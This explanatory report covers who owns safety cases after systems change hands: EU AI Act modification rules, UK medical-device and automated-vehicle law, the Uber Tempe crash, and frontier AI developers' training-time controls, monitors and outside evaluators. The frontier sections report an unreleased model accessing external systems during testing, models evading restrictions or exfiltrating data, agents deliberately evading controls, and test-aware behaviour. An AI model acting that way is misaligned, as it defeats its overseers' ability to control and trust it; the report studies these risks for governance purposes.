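Schnurr wants most routine updates to stay outside the rule so that companies do not avoid improving their systems. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, companies that could benefit from a narrow rule. But he also suggests checking periodically whether several small updates have added up to a substantial modification. That would guard against two changes to the factory press that are each acceptable alone but could together injure a worker.

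### New uses that the rule may miss

The Act is less clear when the operator changes only the use, as the builders of Ariane 5 largely did. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as "a change to an AI system". If a hospital starts using its unaltered stroke software on children, it could argue that the system has not changed. Article 25's rule on changed purposes would not apply, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. Recital 128, however, treats a change of intended purpose as enough to require a new assessment. The recital's reading is better for safety, because patients on whom the software has not been tested are at risk even if nobody edits it.

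General-purpose systems such as chatbots raise a different difficulty, because they have no original conformity assessment for a specific purpose. A company that builds a tool on a chatbot to filter job applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the same applies if a company gives all its staff a chatbot and some recruiters use it to summarise applications or compare candidates. The company may never have decided to use it for recruitment. Responsibility is even harder to assign if an AI agent takes up such a task by itself while pursuing a broader goal. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these rules.

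### What the first provider still has to do

Once a modifier becomes the provider, the first provider stops being the provider of that specific system. The modifier may know why it made the change but very little about the rest of the software. Article 25 therefore requires the first provider to cooperate. As amended, it specifies that this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
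- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The second item would cover a limit like the one in the Ariane software, provided the supplier knew about it. The Ariane engineers had decided the horizontal bias was safe without fully analysing what values it could take after lift-off, so a list of known limitations might have left out that limit.

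The first provider can avoid these duties by clearly prohibiting anyone from changing its system into a high-risk one. This is understandable for a chatbot developer with thousands of customers it cannot supervise. But a customer that ignores the restriction still becomes the provider, and must then assess the system with no right to the developer's help.

A separate rule requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the provider on the information and help the provider needs. That rule has no similar opt-out, and Schnurr says it is unclear whether a developer that opted out under the other rule could still owe help as a supplier. The supplier rule exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models.

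Schnurr also finds no direct duty on a modifier to tell the first provider about its changes. If the first provider later discovers a dangerous fault, it may not know which modified systems contain that fault. Railway suppliers have a similar problem once their conditions have passed through several other companies.

### Modifying a general-purpose model

A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside a chatbot, is subject to its own rules whether or not anyone uses it for a high-risk purpose. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who is responsible after another company modifies such a model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines cover this case. According to Schnurr, a modifier may become the model's provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most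 capable models).

The guidelines use computing power as the indicator. Whoever modifies a model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁴. Few companies that adapt a model for their own product would use that much.

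This threshold is easy to apply but is a poor guide to safety. A company could remove a model's safeguards with a small amount of extra training and stay far below the threshold. If the company then sold the model as part of a recruitment system, it would still have to meet the high-risk rules for that system. If it used the model for a purpose outside the high-risk list, it might not have to make a new safety argument under either rule.

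Schnurr adds that a company that modifies a model only for internal use generally avoids the model provider's duties. This exception does not apply if the internal process is essential to a service for others, if it affects people's rights, or if the model poses systemic risk.

### When the European rules apply

The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, a week before that deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives these new dates:

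| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed purposes, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2028 |

The amendments also clarify a grace period for older systems. If a provider has lawfully sold or put into service one unit of a type and model before the rules apply, it can keep supplying that type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

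This gives providers a reason to leave old designs alone. A company that discovers a weakness in its recruitment software in 2028 might have to choose between leaving the weakness in place and making a correction that brings the whole system under the Act. Railway companies have a similar reason to tolerate known errors when any correction means repeating an approval. The explanation of the grace period refers only to design changes, so it is unclear what happens when a customer puts an old system to a new use.

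### An English hospital whose supplier changes a device

British device law leaves more of the duty with the developer. An NHS organisation that uses a device but did not help develop it is called an "adopter". According to *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption*, guidance from the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, an adopter has no legal duties under the device regulations if the device changes. The developer must keep the device safe and may need new approval if it adds a function or changes the intended purpose.

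The hospital still has duties under the NHS standard DCB0160. After a significant change to the device or its surroundings, it may need to reassess clinical safety. For the stroke software, it might check whether a new version raises more alarms than the night shift can review. The developer's approval could not cover this, because it depends on how many people the hospital has on duty.

The MHRA also tells hospitals to inform the developer of changes on their side, including changes in the patients or the recommended use. Its example is a hospital that plans to update the operating system a device runs on. The developer has to make sure the device will still work safely, so the two should plan the update together and test the device before it goes live.

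The British and European approaches differ most when the hospital wants to put the software to a new use. Under the MHRA's guidance, the developer may then need to apply for new approval, even though the hospital made the decision. The developer understands the software but may have little reason to pay for trials on children to satisfy one customer. Under the AI Act, if the new use makes the hospital the provider, the work falls to the hospital, which wants the change but may not know how to do the work.

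The MHRA suggests that hospitals and developers agree on a process for managing changes. The purchase contract for the stroke software could require the developer to give a month's notice of each update, explain how the results will differ and keep the old version available while the hospital checks its own safety case. It could also require the hospital to ask the developer before using the software on a new group of patients.

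## Automated vehicles, and who answers when no one is driving

When a prescribing system shows the wrong dose, a pharmacist may notice before a child receives it. A self-driving car may have nobody to catch its errors, because its passengers could be asleep or it could be empty. Engineers therefore have to settle in advance many questions that other safety cases leave to the operator.

A driver who sees a cyclist wobbling in the rain decides at that moment how much room to leave. In an automated car, the gap depends on choices engineers made months earlier: which images they used to train the software, how many errors they accepted and which situations they tested. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, therefore hold that safety engineers have a more direct responsibility for operational decisions when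 a system has no operator. The manufacturer may also be responsible for some duties that continue after release.

Somebody still has to do the rest of the driver's work, such as cleaning the sensors, checking the tyres and deciding whether to send the car out in snow. So a driverless vehicle still needs an operational safety case, but its design case has to cover much more of the driving than an ordinary car's would.

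### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about who was responsible for a crash often mean different things by "responsible". Ryan Conmy and colleagues at the University of York borrow distinctions from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In one of their examples, engineers train a car's software on a public database of more than 100,000 road sign images. Some of the images are mislabelled, and the car fails to recognise a stop sign and crashes.

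| Sense | What it asks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose task was it? | The engineers had to choose suitable images |
| Causal | Who or what helped to bring it about? | The people who mislabelled the images, the engineers and the software |
| Legal | Who must pay compensation or face punishment? | Possibly the engineers' employer, depending on the law |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Perhaps the engineers, for using data that nobody had prepared for safety-critical work |

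The software appears only in the causal row, because nobody can sensibly blame or sue it. The people who labelled the images also helped cause the crash, but they never expected a car to depend on their work.

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), by much the same team, puts such judgements into the standard form "Actor(A) is Responsible for Occurrence(O)". The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. The analyst also has to state the sense of "responsible", because "the company was responsible for the crash" is too vague to check. It could mean that the company had the task of checking that its drivers watched the road, or that its failure to check helped to cause the crash. The first is a claim about a role and the second is a claim about causes, so each needs its own evidence.

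Analysts can use the form before an accident as well as after one. They list everyone with a task that affects safety, draw the links between the tasks, and check whether each task could be missing, late, assigned to the wrong person or too much for one person. For example, if the car's warning could come late, they identify who depends on it and ask what that person could still do.

### What the Uber car did

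The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows why it matters who is responsible when software is driving. The victim, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The test car was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

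| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it |
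| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency, but held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |

The sensors worked, but the software could not predict where Herzberg was going. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and could predict such a crossing only if it consistently classified the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg.

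Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but she got no alert when the second began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash by braking within its limits, the software would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much these choices raised the speed of impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its settings allowed, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The reduction is small because Uber also limited how quickly the car could increase its braking. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, and the same maximum braking, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

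The Volvo that Uber had modified came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes were not set up to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down significantly. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's system on.

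### What Uber expected of the safety driver

With these protections delayed or switched off, the design relied on the safety driver. She had to watch the road and the automated system, keep her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, and the second did the recording. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

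Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did check, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, they found drivers breaking the rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. In safety-case terms, Uber already had evidence from operation against a claim the design depended on.

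Nobody at Uber had the sole job of finding such a contradiction. The self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing automated vehicles, and the federal government only invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment, which it did not evaluate. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone.

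On the night of the crash, the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. It named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign legal blame.

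### Who went to court

Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test how civil law applies to such systems.

In 2020, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*, her plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

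Ryan Conmy and colleagues matched the NTSB's findings to the people and organisations involved. They counted six findings in which Uber had a causal role, including the delayed braking and the removal of the second person, and one in which the safety driver did. They warn that these counts do not measure how much each cause mattered. Only the safety driver has been held criminally responsible for the death.

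### The "liability sink"

A human operator can become a "liability sink", which Ryan and colleagues describe as someone who absorbs the blame for a system's outputs without being responsible for creating them. The term comes from earlier work by Lawton and colleagues. The idea is that a company can put a person beside a machine, give them a task that people do badly, and leave them to answer for the result.

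The Tempe crash fits much of this description. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. The NTSB also cites consistent research showing that people monitor automation for failures very poorly, and do worse as the automation becomes more reliable. The driver had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Engineers who rely on a person to stay alert through hundreds of uneventful hours are assuming something this research contradicts.

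There is also a good case for holding her responsible. Uber had given her three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks and the ban on phone use. Watching the road was her main task, and no one else in the car could do it. Boredom might explain why her gaze wandered, but not why her phone was already streaming before the car reached the public road. A safety case could hardly rely on an operator if operators were never held responsible for neglecting such a task.

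The court punished her for her own conduct rather than for the software's mistakes, so she was not purely a liability sink. It was unfair that no court examined the decisions that made her conduct so dangerous. Her responsibility did not reduce Uber's. Punishing only her gives other safety drivers a reason to put their phones away, but gives companies little reason to check the recordings or pay for a second person.

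Ryan and colleagues are too lenient with Uber when they suggest that its inadequate risk analysis was "possibly not voluntary" because people in the company feared for its survival and felt unable to raise safety concerns. Those pressures could excuse a junior engineer, but they are a weak excuse for the company, whose own managers could have relieved them or stopped the tests. Haddon-Cave rejected a similar excuse for the leaders of the Nimrod project team.

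Ryan and colleagues hope that recording everyone's role in the safety case will protect engineers and operators from unfair blame, but the record could also expose them to it. A company could write "the safety driver will intervene in an emergency" and later use that sentence against the driver in court. The record protects her only if it also shows why the company believed she could intervene, and who was checking. The York team's proposed argument structure partly addresses this, because it includes a claim that the risk one role passes to another is acceptable.

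### Two organisations with duties in Britain

Britain has decided who will be responsible for automated vehicles before most of them arrive. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This is usually the manufacturer or developer. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* explains that the entity takes general responsibility for the vehicle continuing to pass the legal test of whether it can drive itself. This responsibility lasts after the vehicle is sold, so the entity would be responsible for an update that made the driving worse.

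The authorisation must also state where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive itself, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. These limits serve the same purpose as the operating context in a safety case.

Some authorised vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but is not driving. While the self-driving feature is on, this person is generally not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives, but must take over when the vehicle signals them to. The Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge. The operator's duties include knowing where its vehicles are, maintaining them and insuring them.

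The detailed rules do not exist yet, but the duties for a driverless delivery van would probably divide as follows.

| What goes wrong | Who would probably answer for it |
|---|---|
| The van fails to recognise a pedestrian in conditions that its authorisation covers | The self-driving entity |
| The van leaves the depot with mud over a sensor | The licensed operator |
| The van stops at a junction and cannot work out how to continue | The licensed operator for dealing with it, and the self-driving entity if a software fault caused it |

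Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* uses the example of a muddy sensor and asks who would check it, whether cleaning would be enough and who could keep the vehicle off the road. The operator can clean the sensor, but only the developer knows how much dirt the software can tolerate. If the developer's instructions say only "keep sensors clean", both the developer and the operator could claim to have done their part. The developer needs to give a limit that depot staff can check, and to mark it in the design argument with something like an operational claim point.

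Under this division, the self-driving entity stays responsible for how the vehicle drives while another company runs the service. This suits software, because a delivery company could not judge or correct the code. In nuclear power and military aviation, by contrast, the operator's safety case has to cover the design as well. One company can also hold both roles, as Uber in effect did in Tempe, but Uber still did not compare its design assumptions with its drivers' behaviour.

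The Act would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe. Only a user-in-charge of an authorised vehicle has the immunity, and Uber was testing a system that was still in development. Test drivers could therefore still become liability sinks in Britain.

### How far Britain has got

The government has not finished putting the Act into effect. It has consulted on a draft Statement of Safety Principles, which defines how safely the vehicles must drive. *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (October 2026), from the technology trade association techUK, says that Parliament must still approve the final version. techUK expects the remaining consultation, on the wider regulatory framework, around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) had forecast that consultation for 2026 and wider use of the vehicles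 from 2027.

The draft Statement requires the standard of a "careful and competent human driver", which is higher than that of the average driver, who may be tired or distracted. Lucie Clinch and Julian Chamberlayne explain in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous* that the Statement will guide ministers when they decide whether to authorise a vehicle and inform their yearly assessment of how the vehicles perform on the road. The same standard will therefore apply to a vehicle's design and to its operation. The yearly assessment will need data, but the draft does not expressly cover data collection or monitoring.

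Local authorities are also considering their role. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists road danger, passenger safety and dealings with the emergency services among the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

### What UL 4600 asks for after release

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, gives more detail on what should happen to the safety case once the vehicles are on the road. Developers who follow it must produce a safety case that covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance and updates, and have that case independently assessed. The standard does not prescribe a technology or set a pass mark.

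The developer must also collect evidence from the field, including crashes, near misses and situations nobody predicted, and use it to correct the argument. When a measurement breaches a threshold attached to the claims, the developer must find out why and repair the vehicle, the argument or both.

Uber had the kind of data the standard calls for, although the standard did not exist in 2018 and is meant for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could have counted how often the software changed its classification of the same person, since each change erased that person's tracking history. A limit of, say, one change per person in 99 per cent of encounters might have exposed the weakness without anyone being hurt. Uber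 could also have set a limit on how long drivers looked away from the road. After the crash, it installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Field feedback is harder to arrange when two companies share the work. The delivery company would know that its van had stopped at the same junction four times in a week, but the developer would need the recordings to find the cause. Unless regulations or a contract require the delivery company to pass them on, the developer may keep relying on a claim that has already proved false in operation.

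Thresholds would also help with the British principles, which describe behaviour instead of setting numerical targets. techUK supports that choice and wants regulators to judge behaviour in context, which is reasonable because a safe distance from a pedestrian depends on the speed and the road. But one draft principle asks vehicles to be considerate around pedestrians, and two people watching the same recording could reasonably disagree about whether a van was considerate. A developer could state in its safety case how much room the van will leave at each speed and how often it may leave less. Ministers could then ask for those figures in the yearly assessment and compare them with what the vans did.

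## Frontier AI developers that operate what they are still building

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, often start operating a model before they have finished building it. The developer of a driverless van, by contrast, finishes a version of its software before the van uses it to make deliveries.

Much of the work of building a frontier model is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens behaviour that scores well. If the task is to repair a program, the model writes commands and a real computer carries them out. A bad command can therefore do damage while the design is still changing. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing in 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

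The developer's staff use the model for their own work, often long before its release. Customers later connect it to their own tools, give it their own instructions and find uses for it that the developer never considered. Keeping a model private avoids only the risks from customers' use. Anthropic made this point when asked about powerful models that companies use only internally, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios report.

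A new military aircraft also flies before its design is final, and those flights have a separate safety case. But each trial of the aircraft is approved by a person, and a training run with thousands of automated attempts has too many commands for anyone to approve each one.

### The 2024 proposal

In an early proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) treated the release of a model as the main decision. They suggested that the developer write a safety case before a major decision such as deployment, have an independent party review it, and give it to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. They noted that a case could also inform the decision to start training. Their definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that build products on another company's model, so those companies write no case under the proposal.

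A general-purpose model has no "routine use" of the kind the insulin pump's developer could define, so Buhl and colleagues describe the operating context mainly by who can access the model and how. In their sketch of a safety case, anyone with a free online account can use the model for almost anything.

The sketch relies on an "inability argument", which is an argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. If tests show that the model gives experts no useful help with a biological weapon, the developer does not need to know what each customer asks. The argument can therefore cover a very broad context, and the developer can complete most of it before release.

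Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, its developer can no longer base the safety case on the model's inability to cause harm. The developer must instead argue that its safeguards work, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause harm. Either claim depends on what happens in operation, for example whether staff respond when a monitor flags a suspicious account.

The sketch requires the yearly probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. Experience after release cannot confirm a risk that low. Even a clean record as long as the Nimrod's thirty years would be almost no evidence of it, so the developer has to rely on its argument and on evidence about smaller failures.

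Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, still call the debate about frontier safety cases "nascent".

### Documents before training continues

Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, because the company considers developing such a model dangerous in itself.

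In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats a full safety case as the aspiration, because the new behaviour that emerges as models become more capable makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the guidelines also say that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take this into account. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI said it had begun implementing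 these recommendations.

The veto is a good rule because one worried manager does not need to persuade the others. It gives less protection if all the managers rely on the same summary from the team that wants to continue. Similarly, several organisations looked at the Nimrod's safety case, and each assumed another had checked the details.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore do not establish who is responsible for the safety case once an engineer in another department starts using the model.

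OpenAI soon began to describe safety cases as a working requirement. In November it introduced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from the model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is unavailable, the job may not continue.

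Linking each job to a safety case usefully connects the safety argument to daily operation, because researchers have to keep safety cases in mind if they need an approved one to run an experiment. But permission to run does not show that the job still matches the case. If the case covers a model repairing software without access to email, and a researcher later gives the model an email tool, somebody still has to notice that the operating context has changed. The new requirement also does not show that the documents are any better than those OpenAI called an aspiration six weeks earlier.

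### Research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. The company relies on several layers of protection throughout but weights them differently at each stage. Alignment here means how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends, and a sandbox is a computing environment isolated from other systems.

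| Stage | Who uses the model, and what it can reach | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes, without live internet access | Sandboxes and other security barriers, with monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work, and can give it access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
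| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it, with tools of their own | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that, during internal access, OpenAI is particularly concerned about models evading security restrictions or sending sensitive data to places they should not.

Internal deployment therefore changes the main reason for believing the model is safe. During research, OpenAI can argue that a badly behaved model could not reach anything important. Once employees give the model access to important things, the company has to argue that it will behave well or that a control will stop it. Even perfect tests of the sandbox would provide almost no evidence for either claim. The review before internal deployment therefore needs evidence about the model's behaviour and the new controls, not just confirmation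 that research went smoothly.

A safety case needs to show how often a model will misbehave in real use, which is hard to establish from tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to reasoning about what a test is looking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests had made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores help a developer choose between two models, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often the chosen model will misbehave.

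Internal use provides more realistic evidence, but the evidence comes from an unusual group of users. OpenAI warns that its researchers' work may not represent other settings. A million coding sessions by its engineers could show that a model rarely deletes the wrong file while providing little evidence of how it responds to a frightened customer.

### Who has checked

Most of this is OpenAI's account of its own practice, and the checks it describes are internal. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, with oversight by a board committee. In the 2025 framework, the group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject.

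On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says their access can include unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The four organisations have yet to report.

Apollo's task comes closest to testing a safety argument. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will examine:

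- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions.
- Tough tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, the developer would be able to detect it.

The claim about internal use concerns operation, so Apollo cannot assess it from training records alone. Apollo also needs to know how staff use the model and how much of that use the monitors cover.

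Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce will see safety case documents, but its first engagement lasts six weeks and examines OpenAI's alignment tests. METR, which has already helped stress-test OpenAI's monitors, will study one large training run.

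thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This is a serious gap. An assessor could find that a monitor works well and never learn that a team had switched it off. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes a related criticism in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. She says that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

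California's frontier AI law, SB 53, offers another route to verification. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and gives public bodies powers to verify their claims. The paper also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. OpenAI has proposed common industry standards that would require a company to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. But *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

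Other developers have made similar commitments. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. Google DeepMind committed to having its internal governance bodies approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Outsiders can learn from these commitments what each company intended to argue, but not whether the argument for any particular model was good.

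### Controls without a named owner

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI examined who is supposed to operate the controls on AI agents that write a developer's own software. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they modelled a generic frontier developer on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then applied three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants for finding accidents that can happen even when every part works correctly.

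For several controls, they found no person or team named in the public record:

- pausing or restricting a model, or sending its work elsewhere
- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and filing quarterly reports on it

SB 53 makes the last of these a legal duty of the company, even where the public cannot tell which person does the work. The researchers also found a named role that can permit temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw that permission.

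The study used only public documents, so it shows only that outsiders cannot check who owns these controls. A company may have an engineer on call every night with full authority to stop a model, but never have published the fact. OpenAI's September guidelines fill part of the gap by describing which managers can veto a training run, but they cover one developer and one stage.

The study also found weaknesses in the timing of the controls. OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic and that reviews arrived roughly 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read about thirty summaries a week. An agent's change could therefore become part of the company's software before anyone saw a warning. OpenAI's November account describes real-time monitoring of internal use, so the 30-minute figure may be out of date. If a warning did take 30 minutes to arrive, Control Room's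 maximum stopping time of 35 seconds would add only 2 per cent to the delay.

The researchers expect controls to weaken gradually as staff grant more exceptions to the access rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The manager of the storage tank had the same reason to postpone a test that had never found a fault.

One of the three methods, FRAM, assumes that variation in a system comes from people doing their best under pressure. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails if an agent deliberately evades its controls. They propose that companies publish summary measures and give the complete operating data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could then find out who owns each control without the company publishing details that might help an attacker.

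### Where the system ends

A safety case must define the system it covers. For the factory press, that system is the machine and its controls. For a frontier model, the developer could draw the system's boundary in several places.

| What counts as the system | What the developer or customer can show | What the case has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model alone | How it behaves in tests | How people will connect, instruct and monitor it |
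| The model with the developer's sandbox, monitors and staff | Whether the protections contain it during training and internal use | That new tools and permissions will not defeat them |
| The model with the developer's public service | Whether account checks and filters stop known misuse | What customers connect to it |
| The model inside one customer's product | Whether that product is safe for its purpose | That the model and the developer's safeguards will stay as tested |

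A safety case with a narrow boundary is easier to test but leaves out most of the ways the model could cause harm. Widening the boundary covers more of them, but the case's owner then has to vouch for things it may not control.

The boundary is also hard to keep fixed because models help build the environment they run in. Help Net Security describes how code, tests and documents written by agents accumulate in a company's software. Later agents use them as a reference, and human reviewers use them to judge what looks normal. If the agents overlook a kind of error, the tests they write may miss it too. The sandbox in the safety case could depend on software that an earlier model wrote.

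Models can also influence their successors. According to IT之家, developers following OpenAI's guidelines should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including generating training data or grading another model's answers. Suppose a developer finds in June that a model it used in March graded dishonest answers too generously. The safety case for any model trained on those grades is now in doubt, even though that model hasn't changed. The developer could trace the effect with Kelly and McDermid's method, but only if the newer model's safety case recorded which model did the grading.

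Before release, one company usually owns both sides of these boundaries. That should make the handover easier, but Uber owned both sides in Tempe and did not check its assumptions about safety drivers. A developer can avoid this by requiring the team that runs the monitors to confirm, before each review, that the conditions in the safety case still hold.

### What a business customer can argue

After a developer releases a model, thousands of its customers are responsible for operating the systems they build on it. Suppose an energy company builds a customer service assistant on the model and lets it pay refunds of up to £50. The company knows the assistant's instructions and tools and its own customers, but it cannot examine the model's training and has to take the developer's word for most of the safety tests.

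The company can test the finished assistant. If the assistant handles 300 realistic requests without paying a wrong refund, the company has good evidence that it gets fewer than one in 100 wrong, because an assistant with that error rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing the test without a mistake. At 10,000 requests a month, one in 100 would mean about 100 wrong refunds, costing at most £5,000.

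This calculation fails if somebody discovers wording that always produces a refund and posts it online. The company can prepare for that by capping refunds at £2,000 a day, using ordinary payment software that the model cannot alter. Its losses in a 31-day month could then never exceed £62,000. The company can make this argument without understanding the model, because the argument rests on the payment software, which the company can inspect.

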